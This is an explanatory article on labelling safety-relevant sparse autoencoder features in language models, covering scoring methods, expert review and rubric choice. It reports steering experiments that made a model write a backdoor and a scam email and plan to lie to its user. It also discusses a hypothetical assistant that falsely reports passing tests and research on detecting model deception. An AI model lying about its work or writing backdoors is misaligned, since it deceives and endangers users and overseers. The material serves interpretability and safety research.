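# Labelling safety-relevant neural network features with small expert-annotated sets

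## What features are and what it means to label one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. One of its main tools splits a language model's internal activity into thousands or millions of units called features, each of which switches on for some inputs and not others. The tool doesn't name the features. To label one, a person looks at the inputs that switch it on and decides what it tracks, such as French text, legal boilerplate or threats of violence. Only a small share of features matter for safety, such as those related to deception, refusal or weapons. Finding them is slow because an expert can inspect a few hundred features and a large model may have millions. A small set of expert judgements therefore has to support a much larger set of labels that no expert has checked.

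### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the list passed from layer to layer (the "residual stream") has 3,584 entries.

A single neuron, one unit of one layer, is usually a poor thing to label because it tends to respond to several unrelated things. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, and found that the neurons typically fired in multiple unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so it stores each concept as a direction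 in the space of activations, with the directions almost at right angles to each other. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many such directions. Each direction spreads over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. Templeton and colleagues call the hypothesis pragmatically useful but concede that nobody has tested it very thoroughly.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 of them for the Gemma 2 models, the narrowest with 16,384 features. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f(x)$, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

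$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

For Gemma 2 9B, $x$ has 3,584 entries and $f(x)$ has 16,384. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that feature $i$ detects, and multiplying it by $x$ measures how far $x$ points in that direction. The function $\sigma$ then sets the result to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned separately for each feature. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the reconstruction, so $\hat{x}$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the active features' directions.

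Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_0$, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features. Training uses no human judgement. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, one of these autoencoders has an average of about 36 of its 16,384 features active per token.

A dictionary of features never captures everything in the activations. The three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that no feature captured. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of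 its compute.

Concepts can also go missing one at a time. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them, and rare concepts were the likeliest to lack one. Others split: a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest autoencoder became eleven narrower ones in the largest. Anyone hunting for "the deception feature" should expect to find several, or none. (Lieberum and colleagues prefer the word "latent" for the learned unit, precisely because it may not match any concept the model uses.)

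### What an annotator sees

The raw material for a label is a page of activating examples, short passages in which the feature fired, with the strength at each token. Dashboards usually show strength as colour. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, write it out in numbers, as in this worked example from their instructions to a language model:

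| Passage, with active tokens in bold | Strength at each active token |
|---|---|
| and he was **over the moon** to find | over 5, the 6, moon 9 |
| we'll be laughing **till the cows come home**! | till 5, the 5, cows 8, come 8, home 8 |
| there's more **than meets the eye**! | than 5, meets 7, the 6, eye 8 |

An explanation below the examples describes in one sentence what the feature responds to, in this case "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Its scores appear beside it. A real feature from the same work, explained as "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", has a detection score of 0.95 and a fuzzing score of 0.88. Another, with a vague explanation that covers people, places, ideas and organisations, scores 0.68 for detection and 0.56 for fuzzing.

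A language model writes these labels, because there are too many features for people to label by hand. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model under study and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B forty 32-token passages, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a concise description of the pattern. This costs about $200 per million features.

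The choice of passages strongly affects the explanation. For a feature related to buffers, the strongest examples alone led to an explanation about things that separate or protect, which missed "buff", "buffs" and Buffy the television character. It scored 0.74 on detection, while an explanation written from examples across the whole range of strengths scored 0.93. But for a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples led to a good explanation (0.89), while the wider sample led to a mistaken one about prepositions and possession (0.54, close to guessing).

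Some features make little sense when judged only by the passages that activate them. In 2024 EleutherAI, the open research group where most of this work took place, described one that fired on assorted function words and punctuation. The pattern was visible only in the next words the feature made more likely: "her", "she", "herself". Paulo and colleagues call these output features. An annotator who sees only the activating passages will label them as noise.

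### Detection and fuzzing

Both scores treat the explanation as a classifier and measure how well it predicts where the feature fires. In detection, a second language model is given the explanation and a handful of passages, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages where the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its range of strengths, and 100 where it does not. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, either the ones where the feature fired or the wrong ones, and the second model uses the explanation to predict whether the marks are correct. A random explanation scores 0.51 on either test, and the median real explanation scored about 0.75.

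Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree sharply. One feature's explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Nearly every passage contains a linking verb, so the explanation is useful for confirming a highlighted word but useless for picking out the right passages.

An overly broad explanation can also get a high detection score. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, because it covers every true case (high recall) but also many false ones (low precision). "Stop after don't" has high precision but is too narrow, since it misses the cases after "won't". Testing on random passages barely lowers the broad explanation's score, because most features fire on under 0.1% of text and a random passage seldom contains "stop". Similarly,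 if a feature fires only on first-person threats but is explained as "violence", the error would show up in tests on war reporting but not in tests on random passages about gardening or tax law.

Scores are also hard to repeat. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features of two models, changing one element of the procedure at a time, and measured what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. They count 0.75 or more as good. When they drew a new random set of examples, the share for detection fell to 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other, and the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was still the steadiest of the four scores they tried. For fuzzing, the share was only 0.24 and 0.27 even when they just reworded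 the explanation.

That result is hard to reconcile with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing was the closest of their scores to human ratings, since a score that mostly measures noise should not correlate well with anything. The studies used different models and scorers, and neither settles the question. Until it is settled, a team that sends experts only the features above some score cutoff is choosing them partly at random.

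### Labelling a text, labelling a feature, judging an explanation

People use "labelling" for three tasks that apply to different things and go wrong in different ways. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on texts describing drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

Labelling a text means reading a passage, such as a newspaper report of a stabbing, and deciding whether it counts as violent content under a written rubric. This decision does not depend on the model or any of its features.

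To label a feature by concept, an annotator reads many passages where the feature fires, and ideally some where it doesn't, then assigns the feature a category from a fixed list. "Violent content" would be a poor label for this feature, since much of the text that activates it is about theft or drugs. "Harmful content in general" would work, if the list includes it.

Judging an explanation means checking whether a sentence matches the feature's behaviour. "Drugs, theft, slurs, violence and abuse" could be an excellent explanation of this feature without settling which category the feature belongs in. A feature can also have a correct label even if its explanation is clumsy.

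Published human work is spread across all three. Paulo and colleagues had people judge explanations, rating on a four-point scale how well 81 of them fitted passages on which the features fired. Gao and colleagues used human input in the form of text labels. They assembled 61 datasets of texts with yes-or-no labels and looked for the single feature that best predicted each dataset's labels.

Templeton and colleagues had a rater decide from a machine-written explanation whether a feature stood for a given concept, so a wrong explanation would produce a wrong label however careful the rater was. Their rule was strict enough that a feature explained as "Mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count as a Feynman feature, though one with "especially" in place of "such as" just barely did. The concepts were things like cities, animals and chemical elements, so the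 exercise does not show how reliably anyone can label a feature as being about deception.

### What makes a feature safety-relevant

Templeton and colleagues call features safety-relevant if they are "plausibly connected" to ways in which AI systems may cause harm. This is loose enough to include features for nearly anything unpleasant. Under a tighter definition, a feature is safety-relevant if reading or changing it helps someone predict, detect or prevent harmful behaviour by a model. Even then, the term covers three different claims: that the feature fires on text about a danger, that it fires when the model itself behaves dangerously, and that changing it alters dangerous behaviour. The Claude 3 Sonnet features from 2024 show how much these claims differ.

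Researchers found many features that fire on dangerous subject matter, including biological weapons, backdoors in code, scam emails, flattery, manipulation and "treacherous turns". But the strongest examples for treacherous turns are about companies that change their behaviour after an acquisition and prosecutors who go back on a deal. Those for "biding time" are mostly about people waiting for revenge. These features respond to human treachery in films and forum posts, which any model trained on a wide range of text has to represent.

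The researchers used steering to gather evidence that changing a feature changes the model's behaviour. They fixed a feature at several times its normal maximum and had the model generate text.

| Feature | What activates it | What happened under steering |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Security vulnerabilities; images of people bypassing security | Wrote code with a buffer overflow |
| Backdoors | Discussion of backdoors; images of hidden cameras | Wrote a backdoor that opens a network port |
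| Secrecy | Talk of covert operations and secret orders | Planned, in its scratchpad, to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | Fraudulent offers of money | Wrote a scam email it would ordinarily refuse to write |

Templeton and colleagues caution that steering of this kind may force the model into something its training taught it to resist, and gives little evidence of what the model does without steering. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes a worse case, in which an edit to a model's activations changed its answer as predicted, but through a pathway the model had not been using before the edit.

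There was almost no evidence for the remaining claim, that a feature fires when the model misbehaves. The closest is a test in which the researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it said that it had, although it cannot do this. A feature for internal conflict and dilemmas was active just before the reply, and turning it up made the model repeat the word and admit that it could not forget. This is a nice result, but it comes from a single prompt, and a feature for dilemmas is not the same as a feature for lying. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and say that their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety.

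An expert who labels a feature "deception" after reading twenty activating passages has shown, at most, that it fires on text about deception. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider even that evidence weak until the description also predicts the feature's behaviour on unseen passages, including near misses. Showing that the feature tracks the model's own deception requires labelled transcripts of the model deceiving and not deceiving.

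### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies, in which researchers used SAEs for tasks including detecting unsupported answers, steering refusals, removing hazardous knowledge and improving document search. In October 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire described a production system, built with the Japanese firm Rakuten, that detects personal data with classifiers trained on SAE features. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) addresses the related task of monitoring topics.

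Researchers disagree about whether SAEs are the right tool for such jobs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had produced Gemma Scope, published negative results in March 2025 and gave SAE research a lower priority. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites that decision and asks in its subtitle whether SAEs beat random baselines. Lamsiyah and colleagues report in their survey that, in several settings, SAEs trained on networks with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models. A good average score therefore does not prove that the model learned the concepts.

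Simpler methods also do well in direct comparisons with SAEs. On a benchmark for steering a model's output language, a direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, while its SAE counterpart scored 42.3. The two operated at different layers, which may explain part of the gap. In text classification, SAE features have a smaller advantage when they are compared with a strong probe (a simple classifier on the raw activations).

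Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a probe when the target is already known, and turning to an SAE when a reusable vocabulary of features would help with discovery or with comparison across many questions. If a safety team is looking for violent content and everyone agrees what that means, labelling texts is probably a better use of expert time than labelling features. Labelling features makes more sense when the team does not yet know which categories it needs.

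## Why labels need expert judgement and repeated revision

A team that labels features to work out what its categories should be has no correct labels to check against. The first label is a guess based on a handful of passages, and someone has to test it on other passages chosen to prove it wrong. The team often revises the label after this test, and sometimes the list of categories as well.

### One labelling cycle

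A hypothetical feature in a chat model activates most strongly on ten passages from novels and film synopses, in which, for example, a husband hides an affair, a spy gives her handler a false name, and a boy blames the dog for a broken window. An annotator with three hundred features to label would probably choose the obvious label, "deception", and move on.

A more careful annotator also reads passages that activate a feature weakly, because they can differ from those that activate it strongly. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, using SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small open model. They gave Llama 3.1 70B five passages that all activated the same feature, four from one tenth of the feature's range of strengths and one from another tenth, and asked it to pick the odd one out. If the feature detected just one concept, Llama would have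 had to guess, and would have been right about 20% of the time. It was right 51% of the time when the four came from the strongest tenth and the odd one from the weakest.

Suppose the weaker passages for feature 5120 are a fable in which a fox flatters a crow and a short story about a card sharp. Both involve trickery, but both are also fiction, as were the ten strongest passages. The feature may track deception, fiction, fiction about lying, or just words such as "lie" and "false".

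More passages of the same kind will not separate these. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda for tools that let specialists question and correct a model, describes the same problem with a neuron that is active for a 72-year-old patient. It might detect age, risk factors or numbers above 50. The proposed remedy is to write inputs on which the hypotheses disagree, such as a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few. For feature 5120, the annotator could write these texts (the strengths are invented, like the feature):

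| Test text | Fires if "deception"? | Fires if "fiction about lying"? | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel: a son tells his mother the shop was shut; he never went | Yes | Yes | 8.1 |
| The same scene, but he went and the shop was shut | No | No | 0 |
| Audit report: a finance director hid losses from the board | Yes | No | 0 |
| Chat transcript: an assistant reports that all tests passed, but it ran none | Yes | No | 0.2 |
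| Film synopsis: a nurse forges her references | Yes | Yes | 6.4 |

The two versions of the shop scene are a contrastive pair, meaning two texts as alike as possible except that only one contains the concept of interest. They share their genre, characters and most of their words, so the difference in strength must come from the lie, which rules out "fiction" as the label. The audit report and the chat transcript rule out "deception". The feature can't be a keyword detector either, because the shop scene never uses the word "lie". The label therefore becomes "fiction about lying".

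The annotator then tests the new label in the same way, with a memoir about a dishonest father, a novel whose hero is sincerely mistaken, and a stage play about a con man. If only the play activates the feature, the annotator keeps the label. Barez's rule is to stop when the hypothesis correctly predicts behaviour across diverse inputs, which is stricter than requiring it to fit the examples that suggested it. Barez also notes that some components respond only to a combination of concepts, such as patients who are both elderly and at high risk. An annotator can recognise such a component when every single-concept hypothesis fails but the combined one succeeds, as with fiction and lying here.

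The rubric may still have no suitable category for the result. Suppose its categories are violence, weapons, refusal, deception and "not safety-relevant". If the team files feature 5120 under deception and uses it to monitor for dishonest models, the monitor will go off whenever a user asks for help with a spy novel, and will miss the assistant that ran no tests. If the team files it as irrelevant, it loses a feature that could help distinguish stories about lying from real lies. The team would do better to split the category into "depicts deception" and "active when the model deceives", and to require transcripts of the model's own behaviour for the second. It must then review every feature already labelled "deception", because annotators used the old definition. This review is tedious, and is probably the step teams are most likely to skip.

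### The same feature on different data

Feature 5120 would have been harder to catch if the annotator had drawn every passage from novels, because they could not have seen that fiction mattered without nonfiction passages for comparison.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues described the general problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an early Google language model. They found that a single neuron, or a combination of neurons, could appear to encode one simple concept when it actually encoded something far more complex. This happened partly because common text collections each cover a narrow slice of possible English sentences. The researchers advised testing any interpretation on several datasets.

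In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a study of refusal, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) selected 75 SAE features of Llama 3.2 3B whose average activation differed between harmful and harmless prompts. Feature 1636 fired on harmful prompts that asked for conspiracy theories and fabricated stories, including Holocaust denial and the moon landing hoax. It also fired on harmless requests to extract the subject line from a corporate email. An annotator who read only the harmful prompts would have good reason to label the feature "disinformation", but a team that used it to detect disinformation would get false positives on these email requests.

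The mixture also distorted a later step. Habibi and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts how inclined Llama is to refuse from the 75 features. The linear model has one weight per feature, so feature 1636 got the same weight on conspiracy theories as on emails. The harmless emails pulled that weight below zero, as if a request for a conspiracy theory made refusal less likely.

### Two kinds of expertise

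The negative weight on feature 1636 was an artefact of the feature having two meanings. Other features in the same model also had negative weights, including one for stereotypes of protected groups as inferior and one for requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Habibi and colleagues call these features semantically coherent and attribute their weights to a gap in Llama's safety training that meant it often complied with such requests. The model refused only 62.7% of the harmful prompts overall. A negative weight can therefore come from either a feature with mixed meanings or a real safety problem, and annotators need to know how features can go wrong to tell which.

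That knowledge includes the SAE behaviours covered above, such as splitting one concept over many features or tracking the next word instead of the current one. It also includes knowing to doubt neat explanations. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the features most strongly associated with harmful prompts had the explanation "words related to pedicure and related beauty treatments". The annotation marks it as generic, which is fair if the explanation is right, but it is odd for a beauty feature to fire so much more on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones. The feature plausibly responds to the letters "ped", which also begin "pedophile". Someone used to working with tokens would check that before discarding the feature.

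The other kind of expertise is in the subject matter. A layperson can recognise a passage about nerve agents, but may not know whether a page on organophosphate chemistry concerns pesticides or weapons, since organophosphates include both. Fraud is similarly hard to recognise, because much of it looks like bookkeeping. Li and colleagues found a feature for "layering", the money-laundering practice of moving money through many transactions to hide where it came from. An annotator who doesn't know the term could easily take it for a feature about finance in general.

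A medical scenario in Barez's agenda unintentionally shows why corrections need expert judgement. A model diagnoses a lung infection in a patient who has a cough, feels out of breath and has just taken a long flight. The agenda calls this too pessimistic, suggests that jet lag is more probable, and proposes steering the model's features to improve its answers on similar cases. Many doctors would object, because jet lag does not cause breathlessness, and breathlessness after a long flight is a reason to check for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill. A correction made without medical knowledge would have steered the model towards a milder diagnosis, when the flight points to one more dangerous than infection.

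Few people have both kinds of expertise, so it makes sense to pair a fraud investigator with an interpretability researcher. The investigator judges what each passage is about and which ones are near misses, and the researcher decides what else could explain the activations and how to test those explanations.

### When the text does not settle the label

Subject knowledge is usually enough to decide whether a passage describes a weapon. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the speaker believed and intended. Suppose an assistant writes "All tests passed" when two of them failed. It may have seen the failures and concealed them, it may have misread the output, or it may have been following instructions to play a careless intern in a training exercise. Only the first case is deception in the sense that concerns safety researchers, but the sentence is the same in all three.

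Smith, Chughtai and Nanda make a broader version of this argument in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith et al. argue that researchers lack such examples and face several concrete obstacles to collecting them. They judge proposed workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own.

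An expert can look for evidence outside the sentence, such as the log of what the assistant ran, or its answer to the same question when it has nothing to gain from lying. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a plan to mislead in that reasoning would be strong evidence of deception. The absence of such a plan would be much weaker evidence of honesty, because Barez and others have found that written reasoning does not reliably describe what happens inside the model.

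The chat transcript in the test of feature 5120 cannot replace such evidence, because the annotator made it up and the model under study only read about an assistant that lied. A rubric for deception should let annotators answer "cannot tell" when the evidence is missing. Otherwise they will guess, and their guesses will later look like facts.

### The rubric decides how many features count

For most features, the problem is that people mean different things by "safety-related". Li and colleagues, at Beijing Normal University and Tencent, measured how much this matters while choosing a small set of training prompts that would activate as many safety features as possible. They first had to decide which of the 131,072 features in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B were safety features, and they tried two criteria, both applied by machine.

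One criterion uses firing rates. Let $p_j^{\text{safe}}$ be the share of prompts in a safety dataset on which feature $j$ fires at least once, and $p_j^{\text{gen}}$ the same share for Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$\text{Score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}} - \log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}}$$

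Any feature with a score above zero qualifies. This includes the feature for biological weapons, which scores 15.2, but also a feature that fires on 2% of harmful prompts and 1% of ordinary ones, which scores about 0.7.

For the other criterion, they gave a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the existing machine-written explanation of each feature and asked whether the feature was "safety-related", yes or no. The prompt did not define the term.

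They applied both to a set of harmful prompts and to a set of harmless prompts that look harmful:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Features that fired at all | 77,291 | 65,322 |
| Safety features by firing rate | 54,390 | 30,861 |
| Safety features by the language model's answer | 8,718 | 7,956 |
| In both sets | 7,509 | 5,480 |

On the harmful prompts, the language model picked 8,718 features, and the other set is about six times as large. The two sets agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. The larger set contains 86% of the language model's picks, but it also contains 70% of all the features that fired, so it would share about 6,100 features with a random draw of 8,718. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is about 0.05 for these counts.

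Either criterion can be reasonable, depending on what the labels are for. The firing-rate score picks up whatever tends to accompany harmful requests. This includes a feature for academic roles, because people who try to trick a model into answering often pose as researchers. The language model picks explanations that sound dangerous. A team looking for jailbreak attempts might want the academic feature, while a team cataloguing dangerous topics would not.

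When Li and colleagues rebuilt their training set from the language model's picks, the models trained on it refused more harmless test prompts. The refusal rate rose from 28% to 39% for a Llama model and from 16% to 19% for a Qwen model. The Llama model gave unsafe answers about as often as before, averaging 4.4% in both cases.

The paper also includes manual labels for the 50 features with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, assigned by reading the explanations. Of the top 50, 40 are labelled "safety", and none of the bottom 50 are. This is reassuring about the extremes, but the cutoff is at zero, where features hardly differ between the datasets and have no manual labels. Some of the 40 "safety" labels are debatable, such as those for features about women's health and reproductive rights, and about electoral processes and governance. A rubric would have to state whether frequent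 mention in harmful prompts makes a topic a safety topic. Two doctors, or two election lawyers, could disagree about this even if both understood the feature correctly.

### People and language models as labellers

If labels depend so much on the written rule, a language model with a good rubric might label features as well as an expert for far less money. Several studies have compared people with language models on parts of the labelling task.

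| Study | Task | Sample | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Find the passage on which a feature did not fire | 56 features; 40 for the comparison between people | Correlation 0.87 | Correlation 0.84 |
| Lasy and colleagues | Decide whether marked words fit an explanation | 150 passages | Kappa 0.49 | Kappa 0.60 |
| Habibi and colleagues | Rate a machine-written label | 25 labels | Kappa 0.65 | Not measured |

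Paulo and Belrose measured how understandable a feature is without using explanations. They showed a labeller five passages, four on which the feature fired and one intruder on which it didn't, and recorded how often the labeller found the intruder. People succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest part of the feature's activation range. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores but tended to be lower.

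The human judges were the two authors, who know SAEs very well and were not judging anything about safety. The comparison with Claude rests on only three to five trials per feature. Claude's correlation was 0.86 with one author and 0.69 with the other. More importantly, the correlation measures whether people and Claude find the same features easy. Both would probably find feature 5120 easy, since an audit report stands out among four scenes from novels, and both might still mislabel it "deception".

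*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) studied language models that contain many sub-networks and send each token to only a few of them. These sub-networks are called experts, but the term does not refer to human experts. The study used SAE features to write explanations of what each sub-network handles, and had a language model judge whether marked words in a passage fitted the explanation. To check the judge, two people labelled each of 150 passages, six for each of 25 sub-networks.

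The two people gave the same answer 81% of the time, and a person and the language model agreed 86% of the time. The kappas are much lower, at 0.49 and 0.60, because one answer was given for most passages, so two labellers guessing at the same rates would have agreed on about 62% of them. With uncertainties of 0.165 and 0.150, the difference between the kappas could easily be due to chance. The paper concludes that the language model is a practical stand-in for human raters. That holds for this task, but if two people agree only moderately, a model can match them without being very good. The paper does not describe the raters' background. The task also came with a finished explanation, so nobody had to decide what a sub-network was for.

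Habibi and colleagues' work comes closest to safety labelling, since all 75 of their features relate to refusal. GPT-5.4-mini wrote a label for each feature after seeing contrasting examples, and two researchers rated the quality of 25 labels, with an average score of 0.76 out of 1. Raters may accept a plausible label that they would not have written themselves, so these ratings are weaker evidence than two people writing the same label from scratch.

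In medical imaging, the checking of labels has so far been fully automatic. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of two image models for about 910,000 CT and MRI images. MedGemma, a medical model that reads both images and text, described 100 features from each image model, chosen because their images showed the most consistent anatomy. A separate run of MedGemma was then given the same images and five descriptions to choose from. It ranked the right description first for 83 features of one image model and 70 of the other, compared with the 20 expected from guessing.

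This test is easy because the wrong answers were descriptions of other features chosen at random. If those descriptions mostly concerned another part of the body, MedGemma could choose correctly even when the true description was vague or slightly wrong. A harder test would offer descriptions of neighbouring anatomy, or of the same anatomy with and without a tumour, though this dataset contains no diseased patients. A trial search for abdominal CT scans of an elderly patient, using one image model's features, returned pictures of the chest. Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation "a key next step".

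*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), from the non-profit research lab Transluce, reported that its machine-written descriptions of neurons outscored human ones. The descriptions were scored by simulation, in which a language model reads a description and predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token. The score is higher the better these predictions track the real values, so a list of trigger words may score higher than a sentence that tells a person what the neuron is for. A pipeline can also write many candidates and keep the one that scores best, whereas a person usually writes one. The result is good evidence that machines write more predictive descriptions, but it says little about whether they would notice that a "deception" feature is about novels.

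Across these studies, language models do about as well as the people they were compared with, and for ordinary features that is probably enough. But those people were mostly researchers or raters of unstated background. None of the studies compared a model with weapons, medical or fraud specialists on labelling safety features. The one labeller with clearly relevant experience, a content reviewer with over three years in AI safety hired by Li and colleagues, judged texts rather than features. Following written guidelines, the reviewer passed 91% of 200 machine-written prompts as harmless but likely to provoke a refusal. With only one reviewer, the study could not measure how well experts agree. The case for expert labels rests mainly on examples like the pedicure feature and the long flight, which are good reasons to use experts but do not show how often an expert would catch something that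 a model misses.

### Expert corrections as ground truth

Barez argues that interpretability has no systematic ground truth and that researchers mostly accept an interpretation because it seems reasonable. Barez proposes judging an interpretation by its use instead. If an explanation lets a specialist spot an error that they could not see before, it captured something real, and if a change based on the explanation fixes the error, the explanation located the right part of the model.

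The proposed experiment gives specialists a set of predictions, some with known errors, and measures how many errors they catch and how quickly. One group sees the new explanations, and others see no explanation, the model's own account of its reasoning, or a generic map of which inputs mattered. It also measures how often an explanation leads specialists to reject a correct prediction, because a label such as "deception", wrongly attached to a harmless feature, could make them distrust good answers.

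The "deception" label on feature 5120 would do badly on the test of whether it helps fix errors. A team that believed the label might suppress the feature to make the model more honest. The model would still report tests that it never ran, and its spy fiction might get worse. This failure would show that the label was wrong, even if people disagreed about how to define deception.

A successful repair is harder to interpret, because an edit can work through a pathway the model had not been using, as in the case from Lamsiyah and colleagues. Corrections can also be wrong. Barez wants them to change the model permanently so that each one benefits every later user, but a mistaken correction would reach all those users too. The jet-lag scenario shows how easily a plausible mistake can be recorded as a correction. Barez plans to verify each change and watch for side effects. The work is still "a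 proposed research agenda, not a finished system", as Barez describes it, and has no experimental results.

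## Finding features with a small set of labelled texts

When a team already knows which concept it wants to find, it can start from texts instead of features. An expert labels some texts by whether they contain the concept, and a program looks for features that fire on the texts that contain it but not on the others. The expert never has to look at most of the features. Because the labels do not depend on the model, the team can reuse the labelled texts on the next model.

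### One feature as a classifier

Suppose an expert has labelled 200 forum posts, half of which contain a threat. A program runs each post through the model and the SAE and records the strength of every feature at every token. It then treats each feature as a simple classifier that predicts "threat" when the feature fires and "no threat" when it doesn't. The program compares these predictions with the expert's labels and counts the threats on which the feature fired (true positives), the other posts on which it fired (false positives) and the threats it missed (false negatives). It scores each feature from these counts, ranks the features and passes the top few to the expert. Gao and colleagues did much the same when they looked for the best single feature for each of their 61 datasets.

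Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used small labelled sets to find features for 500 concepts in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with machine-written explanations. For each concept they had 72 short texts that contained it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 that did not. They scored features by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a random text without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Features chosen by their Neuronpedia explanation scored 0.695 on average, while features chosen by how well they fitted the labelled texts scored 0.917 on new texts.

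These texts were easy to classify, though. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so a feature that responds to a few giveaway words could score as well as one that responds to the concept.

Several features together may also capture a concept better than any single feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested 15 concepts, including types of object in photographs and star ratings in reviews. In one common type of SAE, 13 of the 15 were best captured by several features together. But across both types tested, 12 of the 15 were best captured by a single feature from the other type, which keeps only a fixed number of features active. Whether a single feature works best therefore depends on the SAE as well as the concept. A classifier that uses the whole activation avoids the need to choose features.

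### Calibrated F1

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, built a full labelling pipeline on this idea. Their texts were posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and their labels were the tags that users had put on their own posts, such as "baseball". None of the forums was about AI safety, and no expert labelled anything for the study. The steps are:

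1. Run a forum's posts through Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with about 131,000 features. For each post, record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Turn each feature into a classifier that predicts a tag when this share exceeds a threshold. Try thresholds from 5% to 95%.
3. Score every pairing of a feature with a tag by calibrated F1, and keep the score at the best threshold.
4. Discard tags that occur fewer than 50 times.
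5. Discard features that barely affect what the model writes.
6. Keep the 50 best pairings.

Ordinary F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$. It depends on how common the tag is. If a feature fires wrongly on one untagged post in 500, those errors hardly matter for a tag on half of all posts, but they swamp the correct cases for a tag on one post in 5,000. Scores for different tags are therefore hard to compare. Calibrated F1 estimates what the score would be if every tag had the same reference prevalence $\pi_0$:

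$$F1^c = \max_{\tau}\;\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \dfrac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

Here $\pi$ is the tag's actual prevalence in the dataset and $\tau$ is the threshold from step 2. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001.

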